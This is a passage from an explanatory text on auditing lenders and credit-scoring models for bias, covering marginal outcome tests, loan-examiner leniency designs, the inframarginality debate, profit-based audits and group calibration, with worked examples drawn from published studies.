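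One approach places no restriction on how the lender selected its borrowers. It tests whether any possible repayment outcomes for the rejected applicants would put the lender's current rule on the frontier. If none would, it can construct a single alternative rule that makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the approval gap, whatever those outcomes are.

Suppose a lender approved 80% of the applicants with certain inputs, and only 30% of those borrowers repaid. Even if every refused applicant would have repaid, the repayment rate among all these applicants would be $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 = 44\%$. Refusing them all would therefore produce fewer errors than approving them all, and an auditor can be sure of this without knowing the missing outcomes. If refusing them all lowers both groups' approval rates equally, the gap between those rates stays the same.

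The guarantee applies only to these two measures. For other measures, Liu and colleagues assume that outcomes are missing at random and that overlap holds, which lets the data determine the whole frontier. They count a wrongly refused applicant and a wrongly approved one as equally bad, but a lender usually loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan. An auditor who finds a better rule by their standard would still have to check whether it is better for the lender.

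When the bounds are still too wide, the only option left is to obtain some of the missing outcomes, and the choice of which ones matters a good deal. Mansouri ranks refused applicants by how uncertain their repayment is and how much knowing it would change the measured losses, relative to the cost of finding out. He tested this on loans with known repayment by hiding some outcomes and then revealing a few. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the size of a model's largest errors, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random.

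## Can an audit observe the applicants at the margin directly?

Missing outcomes matter most for estimating a threshold when the applicants are close to it. If a lender approves everyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying, the people who only just get a loan will repay about 85% of the time, however likely the rest of their group is to repay. An auditor who could identify these borrowers could estimate the threshold using their repayment rate, without a beta curve or a guess about applicants far below the cut-off. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the theory, describes identifying marginal applicants as the main difficulty with tests of this kind.

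One way to find out is to see what happens when the lender becomes slightly more lenient. If its approval rate rises from $a_1$ to $a_2$, and the repayment rate among its borrowers moves from $q_1$ to $q_2$, then the extra borrowers repay at the rate

$$r = \frac{a_2 q_2 - a_1 q_1}{a_2 - a_1}.$$

This works only if the same kinds of people apply before and after the change. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in November, of whom 90% repay, and 60% in December, of whom 91% repay. The formula gives 96%. But if the lender kept the same cut-off and had better applicants in December, the 96% does not measure repayment at the threshold. The auditor needs approval decisions that vary for reasons unrelated to the applicants.

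### Strict and lenient loan officers

Lenders that employ people to make decisions often have this kind of variation already, because some loan officers are stricter than others. If the lender assigns applicants to officers at random, each officer sees the same mix of people, and any difference in their approvals comes from the officers. Suppose a strict and a lenient officer each receive 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

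| | Strict officer: approved, repaid | Lenient officer: approved, repaid | Extra loans | Extra loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500, 470 | 600, 560 | 100 | 90 |
| Men | 600, 558 | 700, 641 | 100 | 83 |

The marginal women repay 90% of the time and the marginal men 83%, so women face a stricter standard. Average repayment rates differ much less. Among all the lenient officer's borrowers, 93% of women and 92% of men repay.

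Economists call the result an instrumental-variable estimate. The instrument is the assignment to an officer, which plays the same role as the excluded variable $Z$ in the two-equation model. With $Z = 1$ for the lenient officer and $Z = 0$ for the strict one, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$r_g = \frac{\Pr(D=1, Y=1 \mid Z=1, g) - \Pr(D=1, Y=1 \mid Z=0, g)}{\Pr(D=1 \mid Z=1, g) - \Pr(D=1 \mid Z=0, g)}.$$

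The estimate from comparing two loan officers is an average over everyone whose repayment probability lies between the officers' thresholds. The closer the thresholds are, the less the shape of a group's risk distribution affects this average.

The design has four conditions. Applicants must be assigned to loan officers as good as randomly, perhaps only within a branch and month, and the officers must differ in how often they approve. The officer must affect repayment only through the approval, which rules out officers who also set the interest rate or coach their borrowers. Finally, the lenient officer must approve everyone the strict officer would have approved, a condition called monotonicity.

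Without monotonicity, the auditor can misestimate the repayment rate of marginal applicants. Suppose the lenient officer approves 120 women whom the strict officer would refuse, but refuses 20 whom the strict officer would approve. The 120 repay 90% of the time and the 20 repay 60% of the time. The auditor sees 100 more approvals and $108 - 12 = 96$ more repaid loans under the lenient officer, and concludes that marginal women repay 96% of the time, which is higher than the rate for either group.

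Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026) note in *Leniency Designs*, a manual for such studies, that monotonicity means all officers rank applicants in the same order and differ only in their approval thresholds. This is a strong assumption when officers have different skills and priorities. A weaker condition is enough when there are many officers. For each applicant, the officers who would approve must be more lenient on average than those who would refuse.

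When there are many officers, the auditor has to estimate each one's leniency from a limited number of cases. If these include the applicant's own case, the estimate partly reflects how good that applicant was. The usual remedy is to exclude the applicant when calculating the officer's approval rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that this can still leave a bias when the analysis also controls for many branches and months, and they recommend an estimator that handles the exclusion and the controls together.

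The method also needs a lot of data, because the auditor never sees which borrowers are marginal and has to infer their repayment from a small difference between two large totals. In the example, the seven-point gap between women and men has a standard error of about 13 points, so an auditor couldn't distinguish it from zero. Making the gap statistically significant would take roughly 13,000 applicants of each sex per officer.

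### Immigrants, older people and women at a UK lender

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applied the design to a British company that makes small, expensive loans to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663%. The sample has 45,507 first-time applications from 2012 to 2014, handled by 254 loan examiners in the company's branches. The applicants were 56% women and 40% immigrants, with an average age of 34.

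The company assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation. Native-born applicants could get any examiner on duty, while immigrants got one of their own nationality. The team therefore compared examiners only within the same branch, month and nationality. Examiners could approve or reject any applicant above a minimum credit score, but had no control over the loan's amount, price or length. The most lenient examiner was 36 percentage points more likely to make a loan than the strictest. Taken together, the recorded characteristics of applicants were similar for lenient and strict examiners, as random assignment implies.

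The team estimated two outcomes for marginal borrowers. Long-run profit is everything a borrower paid the company, on the first loan and all later ones, minus everything the company lent them. The short-run outcome is default on the first loan, shown here as repayment. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Group compared with reference group | Profit, reference group | Difference in profit | Repayment, reference group | Difference in repayment, points |
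|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, with native-born | £197 | +£570 (173) | 54.7% | +2.5 (11.4) |
| Older, with younger | £340 | +£348 (163) | 50.5% | +14.4 (10.4) |
| Women, with men | £171 | −£10 (128) | 48.6% | +8.3 (11.9) |

By the profit measure, the company held immigrants and older applicants to a stricter standard, since it rejected people from both groups who would have earned it more than the native-born and younger applicants it accepted. The measure shows no such gap for women. A simple comparison of average borrowers understated both gaps, at £102 for immigrants and £88 for older borrowers, and wrongly suggested bias against women.

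None of the differences in repayment is statistically significant, so Dobbie and colleagues conclude that the examiners' decisions were unbiased by this measure. They attribute the contrast to how the examiners were paid. Their bonus rose with the number of loans they made and fell with defaults in the first few months. But the company made most of its money later, when borrowers topped up their loans over the next year or two, and repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. Immigrant and older borrowers were more likely to default early than others who were equally profitable in the long run, perhaps because they had less cash to absorb a shock. An examiner who cared only about early default would therefore refuse too many of them, even without prejudice.

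Other evidence supports this account. Stricter examiners had fewer defaults than lenient ones, as one would expect if they turned away the riskiest applicants. But they earned the company less profit than it would have made by refusing the same number of applicants at random.

The repayment estimates, however, are weak support. The 95% confidence interval for older applicants runs from 6 points below younger applicants to 35 points above, and the interval for women runs from 15 points below men to 32 above. These ranges are compatible with equal repayment thresholds, but also with a much stricter threshold for older applicants or women. Even the profit estimate for women is compatible with a gap of about £250 in either direction. The team also calculated examiners' leniency separately before entering it in the regression, a common practice that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues now advise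 against.

An automated lender must also choose which outcome its model should predict. If it trains the model on early default, it can hold everyone to the same repayment threshold and still refuse the more profitable older applicants. Dobbie and colleagues trained a model on long-run profit instead and estimated that it would earn the company 21% more per applicant. They found no sign that its predictions were too low for immigrants, older people or women. The 21% is probably optimistic, since they had to assume the model's predictions were right for people who never took out a loan.

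### Does a gap at the margin show bias?

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) argue in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that even perfect knowledge of marginal outcomes can mislead an auditor when decision makers consider things the auditor can't see.

Suppose an officer requires an 80% chance of repayment from existing customers and 90% from new ones, and applies these standards equally to women and men. Half of the women and half of the men are existing customers, but the auditor's data don't show which. Many men have a repayment probability near 80%, and many women have one near 90%. If the officer becomes slightly more lenient, the next 100 men to get loans might be 75 existing customers and 25 new ones, and the next 100 women might be 25 existing customers and 75 new ones. The marginal men then repay 82.5% of the time and the marginal women 87.5%. The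 auditor finds a gap of five points, although the officer's standards don't depend on sex. An auditor can also miss a real double standard if the different mixes of existing and new customers cancel it out.

The objection is powerful because the hidden factor has no connection with sex. Monotonicity doesn't help either, because it concerns differences between officers, and the problem arises within a single officer's decisions. Canay and colleagues show that the test is valid if the decision maker compares the expected outcome with a cut-off that may differ between groups and officers but doesn't depend on anything else the auditor can't observe.

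Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies that the test needs no such restriction if a decision maker is defined as unbiased when the decisions could have come from a single threshold $t$ and accurate predictions based on some set of information, which may include race or sex. Everyone at the margin then has a predicted repayment probability of $t$, and because accurate predictions are right on average, marginal applicants in every group must actually repay at the rate $t$. If the rates differ between groups, the decisions can't have come from accurate predictions and a single threshold.

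The officer with two kinds of customer fails Hull's test, because an applicant with an 85% chance of repaying gets a loan only if they are an existing customer. The two sides agree about what happened in such a case but disagree about whether to call it bias. Hull also accepts that we can't tell from a gap alone whether it is caused by prejudice, mistaken beliefs or the pursuit of some other goal.

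The dispute matters less for an audit of effective thresholds than for a claim about motives. Women at the officer's margin do repay more often than men at the margin, and the auditor next has to explain why. This is easier with software than with a person, because the auditor can check whether the cut-off depends on being an existing customer and, if it does, estimate separate gaps for new and existing customers.

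Equal repayment at the margin doesn't rule out discrimination either. A lender that uses sex as an input, predicts repayment accurately and applies one threshold to everyone will still pass an outcome test. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to discrimination. Some of that discrimination was of this statistical kind, which outcome tests miss.

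### Lenders that don't aim for profit

Hull's definition assumes that the decision maker has a known goal. Profit may be the wrong goal for a microfinance charity or a public bank, which may knowingly accept lower returns on loans to poor applicants. In *How to identify lending bias when the lender's goal is not profit?*, Cozarenco and Szafarz (2024) propose comparing recovery rates instead, where the recovery rate is the amount the lender gets back relative to the size of the loan.

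Their method estimates the differences between women and men in approval and recovery, without isolating marginal applicants. It uses a two-equation model like the one for correlated errors. As in the robust outcome test, a higher recovery rate together with a lower approval rate counts as strong evidence of bias against women. Unlike in that test, a difference in only one of the rates also leads to a finding, of weak bias. The reverse patterns indicate a bias in women's favour, which a socially minded lender may intend.

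Cozarenco and Szafarz consider the method especially suitable for online lending, where no officer meets the applicant and the researcher can control for everything the lender saw. The method's verdicts assume that one group is consistently the better risk, meaning that at every level of repayment probability, the share of its members above that level is at least as large as the other group's. Cozarenco and Szafarz suggest testing this assumption on the predicted recovery rates.

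The weak verdicts can be wrong even when this assumption holds. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment from everyone. Among women, 60% have a 95% chance of repaying and 40% have a 60% chance. Among men, 60% have an 85% chance and 40% have a 60% chance. The lender approves 60% of each sex, but approved women repay more often, so the verdict is weak bias against women. That verdict is wrong because the threshold is the same for both sexes, which is the inframarginality problem again.

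### Refused applicants for US mortgages

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the risk of mortgage applicants in two ways. They used credit records from 2009 to 2017, drawn from a panel of 50 million American consumers, and had no loan officers to compare.

One method relies on the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine whether banks serve poorer areas. Examinations follow a fixed schedule, every two years for larger banks and every five for small ones, and banks lend more in those areas shortly before one is due. The timing has little to do with local borrowers, so it can be used in the same way as assignment to a lenient officer. If a bank makes ten extra loans before its examination and has three extra defaults, its marginal borrowers default 30% of the time.

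Marginal minority borrowers defaulted on 6.9% of their loans within two years, and other marginal borrowers on 6.3%. The approval thresholds are therefore repayment rates of about 93% and 94%, so there is no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard. The estimates cover refinancing loans in lower-income areas and assume that banks changed only their approval standard before an examination. This assumption is open to some doubt because Fifth Third Bank, for example, waived its fees for home buyers in low-income areas the year before an examination, which might have attracted different applicants. Blattner and Nelson chose refinancing partly because lenders have fewer such options for those loans.

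The other method is to look at applicants' other debts. A person who is refused a mortgage usually still has a credit card or a car loan, and Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on any of these within two years. This covers nearly all refused applicants, including those far below the margin. Among people who got a mortgage, default on other loans predicted default on the mortgage well. Nobody can check whether this holds for people who were refused, and a refusal may itself change how easily someone keeps up with other debts.

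Using this measure, Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used credit score is less informative about disadvantaged applicants. They measured its accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that the score ranks a random repayer above a random defaulter. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Training separate models for each group made almost no difference. About half of the gap came from the credit files, because disadvantaged applicants more often had short histories, few accounts or past defaults, which make future default harder to predict.

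When a score is noisy, a lender relies more on the group's average. Low-risk applicants then look average, and if the average applicant falls short of the threshold, the lender refuses them. In Blattner and Nelson's model, lenders approve about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making the score equally precise for both groups would raise the minority rate by 8 points and close about half of the gap. These figures depend on the model's assumption that risks and errors follow normal distributions. Still, they show that two groups can face nearly the same threshold while one gets far fewer loans than it would with better data.

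### Without loan officers

A fully automated lender applies the same rule to everyone who applies on a given day, so an audit has no strict and lenient loan officers to compare. Any variation in strictness has to come from changes to the rule.

The simplest change is to the cut-off. Hull describes the ideal experiment as getting a decision maker to approve more or fewer people in a random set of cases, which with software means editing one number. The invented lender with a cut-off of 0.85 could use 0.83 for a random half of its applicants. Monotonicity then holds automatically, because everyone who passes at 0.85 also passes at 0.83. An auditor who has the scores can also identify the marginal borrowers directly, as those who scored between 0.83 and 0.85. About 180 such loans to each sex would make a gap between repayment rates of 90% and 83% statistically significant, compared with the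 13,000 applicants per officer in the earlier example. If the lender withholds the scores, the auditor can still compare the two random halves, but needs samples as large as in an examiner study.

The experiment costs little because the extra borrowers are only slightly riskier than those the lender already accepts. Suppose the lender earns £100 on a loan that is repaid and loses £700 on a default. If 90% of the marginal women and 83% of the marginal men repay, it earns an average of £20 per loan to the women and loses an average of £36 per loan to the men, for a total loss of about £2,900 on 360 loans. The results apply only to people close to the cut-off and do not show how likely an applicant who scored 0.60 is to repay. The lender would learn nothing new by raising the cut-off instead, because it already knows how borrowers just above it repay.

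Many lenders change the cut-off for everyone on a single date, for business reasons. This costs the audit nothing, and an auditor with the scores can still see how borrowers in the newly approved band repay. Without the scores, the auditor has to compare applicants from before and after the change, who may differ. Even with the scores, a downturn that hits the self-employed harder than employees could create a gap between the two groups' repayment rates that wasn't there when the lender chose its cut-off.

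A new version of the model also changes who gets a loan, but it breaks monotonicity because it re-ranks applicants, approving some whom the old version refused and refusing others whom the old version approved. The difference in total approvals between the two versions therefore doesn't measure a threshold. An auditor who can run both versions on every application can identify the newly approved and the newly refused. If the lender tests the versions side by side on random halves of its applicants, the auditor can also compare how these two sets of people repay, which shows whether the new version replaced good risks with bad ones in any group. But some of them may have scored far below the old cut-off and far above the new one, or the reverse, so only those who score close to a cut-off provide evidence about its effective threshold. The test adds little to the lender's costs if the lender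 was going to introduce the new version anyway, but the auditor needs access to both versions and has to wait for repayment outcomes.

An auditor learns the most when the lender approves some applicants at random. If the lender approves a random 2% of the applicants it would normally refuse, the auditor can see how people repay at every score below the cut-off. The auditor could then check calibration there, calculate true-positive rates and test any method of reject inference, as Kozodoi and colleagues did with their micro-lender's random loans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues distinguish deciding cases by coin flip, which gives the average effect for everyone, from comparing examiners, which gives it only for people on whom the examiners disagree. The lender doesn't need to refuse anyone at random, since it already observes how its approved borrowers repay.

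These loans are also the most expensive. If 60% of 200 randomly chosen borrowers repay, the same lender earns £12,000 and loses £56,000, a net loss of £44,000. The 80 who default may also end up with debts and damaged credit records that they would have avoided if refused. The lender can reduce both its losses and the harm to borrowers by randomly approving, say, 20% of applicants just below the cut-off and 1% of those far below it. The auditor then has to weight borrowers by the inverse of their chance of approval, and as with the German bank, a few borrowers who had a low chance can dominate the estimate for the whole group.

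## How can one cut-off for everyone hold groups to different standards?

An auditor who has the lender's scores can estimate thresholds without an experiment, using the borrowers who scored just above the cut-off. Let

$$e_g(s) = \Pr(Y = 1 \mid S = s,\ G = g)$$

be the share of group $g$'s applicants with score $s$ who would repay. Plotted against the score, this is the group's calibration curve. If the score is meant to be a probability, it is calibrated for the group when $e_g(s) = s$ at every score. The effective threshold is the height of the curve at the cut-off, $t_g = e_g(c)$, so two groups face the same standard only if their curves meet there. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) calls a rule with this property "marginal outcome fair".

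Suppose the cut-off is 0.80, and 84% of the women and 79% of the men who score exactly 0.80 would repay. Women then face a threshold five percentage points higher, although the rule ignores sex. If scores are four points too low for all women and one point too high for all men, a woman with an 82% chance of repaying scores 0.78 and is refused a loan, while a man with an 80% chance scores 0.81 and gets one.

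Errors elsewhere on the curve don't affect the threshold. If the score underrates women at 0.95, they may have to pay a higher interest rate, but they still get the loan. The gap can also change if the lender moves its cut-off without changing the model, because the two curves may be closer together at 0.90 than at 0.80.

### How wide a band of scores to use

Few applicants score exactly 0.80, so the auditor has to compare repayment across a band of scores above it. Suppose the lender has made 4,000 loans to each sex, with scores spread evenly from 0.80 to 1.00. Women's repayment rises in a straight line from 84% at the cut-off to 100% at the top, and men's from 79% to 99%. On average, the auditor would find these gaps:

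| Band of scores | Loans to each sex | Women repaying | Men repaying | Gap, points | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.82 | 400 | 84.8% | 80.0% | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 1,000 | 86.0% | 81.5% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 2,000 | 88.0% | 84.0% | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 4,000 | 92.0% | 89.0% | 3.0 | 0.7 |

The narrowest band comes closest to the true gap of five points but has too few loans to distinguish its estimate from zero. The widest band includes every approved loan, which makes it the outcome test. Its estimate is precise but measures the wrong quantity, and it gets the direction right here only because women and men have the same spread of scores. FinDev Gateway's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024), a guide for lenders, relies on the widest band when it infers a higher bar for women from their lower average risk. A large number of very safe women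 would produce the same average even if the bar were no higher.

The auditor can also fit a line to each sex's repayment within the band and use its value at the cut-off. This removes the error caused by repayment rising with the score, as long as the true curve is nearly straight within the band, but it roughly doubles the standard error. In the band from 0.80 to 0.90, the lines would give the correct gap of five points on average, with a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 1.1.

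No single band width suits every lender. In a simple comparison, a five-point gap is just statistically significant with about 460 loans to each sex in the band, but an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size requires about 940 to each. It is sensible to choose the band before looking at repayment, and then to also report results for narrower and wider bands. If the gap shrinks steadily as the band narrows, it probably comes from borrowers well above the cut-off.

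*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of scientific peer review, uses the same idea. It compares only the papers that scored closest to the acceptance threshold, and notes that the chance of acceptance still varies within that band. An automated lender approves everyone in the band, so the concern is that their chance of repayment varies. Loan terms can vary too. If women near the cut-off borrow smaller amounts, part of their better repayment may come from lower instalments. The auditor can check this by comparing loans of similar size and length.

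### Why leaving out sex doesn't prevent the gap

A model that excludes sex gives the same score to a woman and a man with the same recorded inputs. If the women with those inputs repay at the rate $r_w$, the men at the rate $r_m$, and women make up a share $w$ of the applicants, the best score such a model can give them is the average

$$S = w\,r_w + (1-w)\,r_m.$$

With $r_w$ at 84%, $r_m$ at 79% and women making up a fifth of these applicants, the score is 0.80. That matches the repayment rate for the applicants as a whole, but it is four points too low for the women and one point too high for the men. The error is larger for the smaller group because that group has less weight in the average. Training on more applicants with the same inputs wouldn't reduce these errors, since the score already equals the correct average.

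An input can also mean different things for different groups. Among a lender's applicants, a two-year break in employment might usually be parental leave for women and unemployment for men. A model given only the break will treat both as the same risk.

However, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) show in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that ordinary training, with no fairness rule added, tends to produce scores that are calibrated by group. They prove that a score can be far from group calibration only if it predicts much worse than the best possible score. A model that does not use sex as an input falls short of that best score whenever knowing an applicant's sex would improve the prediction, so the amount of miscalibration depends on how much sex adds to the lender's other inputs.

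Black and white Americans with the same VantageScore 4.0 credit score can differ quite a lot in how often they repay. The score does not use race, income, age or address. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census data and followed people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650. Over the next four years, 61% of the Black people and 47% of the white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. If repayment meant not falling that far behind in those four years, a lender with a cut-off of 650 would require a 39% chance of repayment from Black applicants and a 53% chance from white applicants.

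Women and men have nearly identical average scores in the same data, but that doesn't show whether women and men with the same score default equally often. Bennett (2025), in *New research reveals widespread bias, inefficiency in credit scoring and mortgage lending*, reports that Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang studied subprime borrowers and found that women generally defaulted no more often than men with the same score. A common cut-off would then be at least as strict for women as for men.

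An auditor who finds that a score is well calibrated across one set of groups can't assume the same for another set. In an example from *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), a risk score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of the outcome among 20-year-olds, but to 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. An auditor who checked only by age would find nothing wrong with this score. Any effective threshold is likewise an average over a group's members, and a finer division may reveal gaps within the group.

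### Profits as a test of 79,251 loans

Coots, Nyarko and colleagues looked for this kind of error at the large US platform whose loans they audited in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (published December 2025, revised June 2026, also titled *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*). The platform approves and prices its loans without human intervention and charges riskier borrowers more, so a mistake about a group's risk should affect how much the lender earns from that group.

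A lender might make one-year loans to borrowers it expects to default 10% of the time, where those who default repay nothing. If it wants a return of 8%, it must charge 20% interest, because $0.90 \times 1.20 = 1.08$. If the women among these borrowers default only 8% of the time, the lender earns $0.92 \times 1.20 - 1$, or 10.4%, on its loans to them. Because this is more than the 8% it wanted, it charged women too much for their risk.

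The test avoids inframarginality if the market is competitive and lenders care only about average returns. Every loan should then have the same expected return, whether the borrower is safe or risky, so a group with more safe borrowers shouldn't be more profitable. The auditor needs only repayment records and group labels, not the lender's inputs or scores.

Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual rate $r$ at which a group's repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out. For three-year loans,

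$$P = \sum_{m=1}^{36} \frac{C_m}{(1+r)^{m/12}},$$

where $P$ is the total amount lent to the group and $C_m$ is what its members paid back in month $m$. They applied this to 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019:

| Borrowers | Defaulted | Average annual percentage rate (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
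| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |

Women and men paid almost the same rate, but women defaulted less often and earned the lender more. Black borrowers paid a higher rate than white borrowers, but not enough to offset their more frequent defaults. By this measure, the platform's prices favoured men and Black borrowers. The analysis estimated borrowers' gender and race from their names, which adds further error.

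The team checked two other possible explanations for such gaps. The first, risk aversion, should have produced gaps in the opposite direction. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, so loans to women would rightly be more profitable if women were the riskier group. But the lender's average target returns were higher for men than for women, and Black borrowers were also among the groups with the highest targets. Loans to men and to Black borrowers also lost a larger share of their principal.

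The second is shopping around. If men and Black applicants were better at turning down expensive offers, the loans they accepted would be less profitable even if the lender had priced all its offers fairly. Only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted an offer in the platform's data from 2021 to 2023. Coots and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a loan's return from its size, its rate and the borrower's estimated risk. They then used it to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for, and the gaps remained. This check is weaker than the first because they fitted the regression to people who had accepted loans in 2019, then used it to predict returns for later applicants, most of whom never borrowed.

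The remaining explanation was errors in the risk model. The lender withheld its score, so the team built a substitute that left out race and gender, using XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees. This "blind" model predicted default accurately for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It clearly underestimated the risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women, which matches the pattern in profits.

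A substitute for the lender's own score can have faults that the score doesn't, so the team also used the interest rate as a stand-in. The rate should rise with the risk the lender estimated. Among borrowers with the same rate, women defaulted slightly less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. An outside auditor can repeat this comparison without access to the model.

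The team then trained an "aware" model that included race and gender, and it was calibrated for every group. Yet the area under the curve, the usual measure of accuracy, barely rose, from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that looked only at this measure would see no reason to worry about the blind model.

Switching to the aware model would raise women's approval rate by an estimated 1.5 points and lower men's by 0.5. Black applicants' approval rate would fall by about 3 points, and the other racial groups' approval rates would rise by about 1. Average rates would go up by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and hardly change for the others. Coots and colleagues offer these figures only as an illustration, because US law doesn't let a lender use race or gender this way.

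They don't know why the blind model errs. One possibility they raise is that borrowers with the same income differ in whether family or friends can help them through a bad month, which none of the permitted inputs record.

As Coots and colleagues note, their audit tests pricing, not approvals. A lender could refuse minority applicants at random and offer fair terms to the rest, and its profits would look the same for every group. The finding on women suggests a stricter approval threshold for them, since a model that overestimates their risk will also turn some of them away. But the team didn't estimate repayment at the platform's cut-off, and the model's error there could be larger or smaller than its average error among borrowers.

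### Equal thresholds, unequal accuracy

A lender can also apply the same effective threshold to two groups and still serve one of them much worse. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In each group, half are better risks, with a 95% chance of repaying, and half are weaker risks, with a 65% chance. The lender can't directly observe which half an applicant belongs to, so it uses a signal that is right 90% of the time for A but only 70% of the time for B.

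A good signal in group A means a repayment probability of $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 65\% = 92\%$, and a bad one means 68%. In group B the figures are 86% and 74%. If the lender uses these probabilities as its scores, they are calibrated for both groups. It requires 80% from everyone, so it approves exactly the applicants with good signals:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
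| Better risks refused | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Weaker risks approved | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Borrowers who repay | 460 (92%) | 430 (86%) |

The adverse impact ratio is 1, and the threshold is 80% for both groups. By the outcome test, the lender even looks lenient towards B, because B's borrowers repay less often. Yet a better risk in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Estimating the threshold more precisely wouldn't reveal this, because the threshold describes how the lender uses its information, not how good that information is.

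The group with the noisier signal gets fewer loans when the cut-off is high and more when it is low. If the lender required 90%, it would approve half of A and nobody from B, whose best applicants score 86%. If it required 70%, it would approve half of A and all of B.

US mortgage lending has some of the same features. Blattner and Nelson found nearly equal default rates among marginal minority and other borrowers, but a less accurate credit score for minority applicants. Credit scores also tend to be lower for Black people who turn out to be reliable. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time* reports that among 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after scoring, the average score was more than 30 points lower for Black consumers than for white ones. Yet Black consumers are more likely to fall behind than white consumers with the same score. The score therefore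 overrates Black consumers when the comparison is between people with the same score, and underrates them when it is between people with the same behaviour.

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, shows that even equally accurate scores can have this effect when groups differ in average risk. In her model, an applicant from group $G$ has a true repayment ability $a$ that the lender can only partly observe, and their expected score is

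$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid a, G] = (1-\gamma_G)\,\mu_G + \gamma_G\,a.$$

Here $\mu_G$ is the group's average ability and $\gamma_G$ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Suppose two groups have averages of 0 and −1, and the score captures half the variation in each. An applicant with an ability of 1 can expect a score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. Hiding the group from the lender doesn't change this, because inputs such as income and debt already reflect the difference in averages. But if the score captures 80% of the variation in the second group, an applicant there with an ability of 1 can expect 0.6.

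Reich calls collecting better data on the lower-scoring group "affirmative information". She tested it on a US household survey, predicting whether people would report being able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. When the inputs were only assets, debt and income, people without education beyond high school were less likely to be classed as creditworthy at every cut-off, even among those who did pay. Adding many more variables for this group raised the approval rate among its members who did pay, at many cut-offs. More of the simulated loans were repaid than when she lowered the group's cut-off instead. But the extra variables included food security and participation in social programmes, and applicants may not want a lender to have this information. The method also works less well for lenient lenders, because a more accurate score pushes some weak applicants below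 a low cut-off.

A better model may also help. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that their machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers. They attribute this to the model's better handling of low-quality data. Blattner and Nelson got almost no improvement from training a separate model for each group, but training separate models is a different change from replacing the score with a stronger model for everyone.

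### Should fair lending rules measure accuracy?

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, argue that fair-lending analysis should also consider differences in how accurately lenders judge each group. US regulators and courts have looked almost exclusively at differences in approval rates, interest rates and fees. In their example, a lender uses highly accurate risk scores for one group and flips a coin for the other. If it approves half of each group, the usual measures show no disparity, although chance alone decides who in the second group gets credit. They call such a difference in accuracy differential validity and propose measuring it by the true-positive rate, the share of would-be repayers who get loans.

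Their legal argument starts from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's purpose of making credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". A creditworthy applicant whose group gets nearly random decisions doesn't have equal access in this sense. They add that the law already requires accuracy in places. For example, lenders may consider age only in a statistically sound scoring system. In 2020 the CFPB also required Upstart to test its model's predictive accuracy by group as a condition of a no-action letter, which gave the company some assurance against regulatory action.

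Inaccurate predictions harm people on both sides of the cut-off. Some who would have repaid get no loan, while others get one they can't afford and default. Caro and colleagues doubt that the profit motive will fix this, because the extra profit from modelling a small group well may not cover the cost, and a lender doesn't bear all the harm to society from refusing a good applicant. Rules based only on approval rates can make things worse by discouraging a lender from adopting a more accurate model that widens the gap in approvals. Caro and colleagues acknowledge that improving accuracy and narrowing this gap can conflict, and leave open how regulators should balance them.

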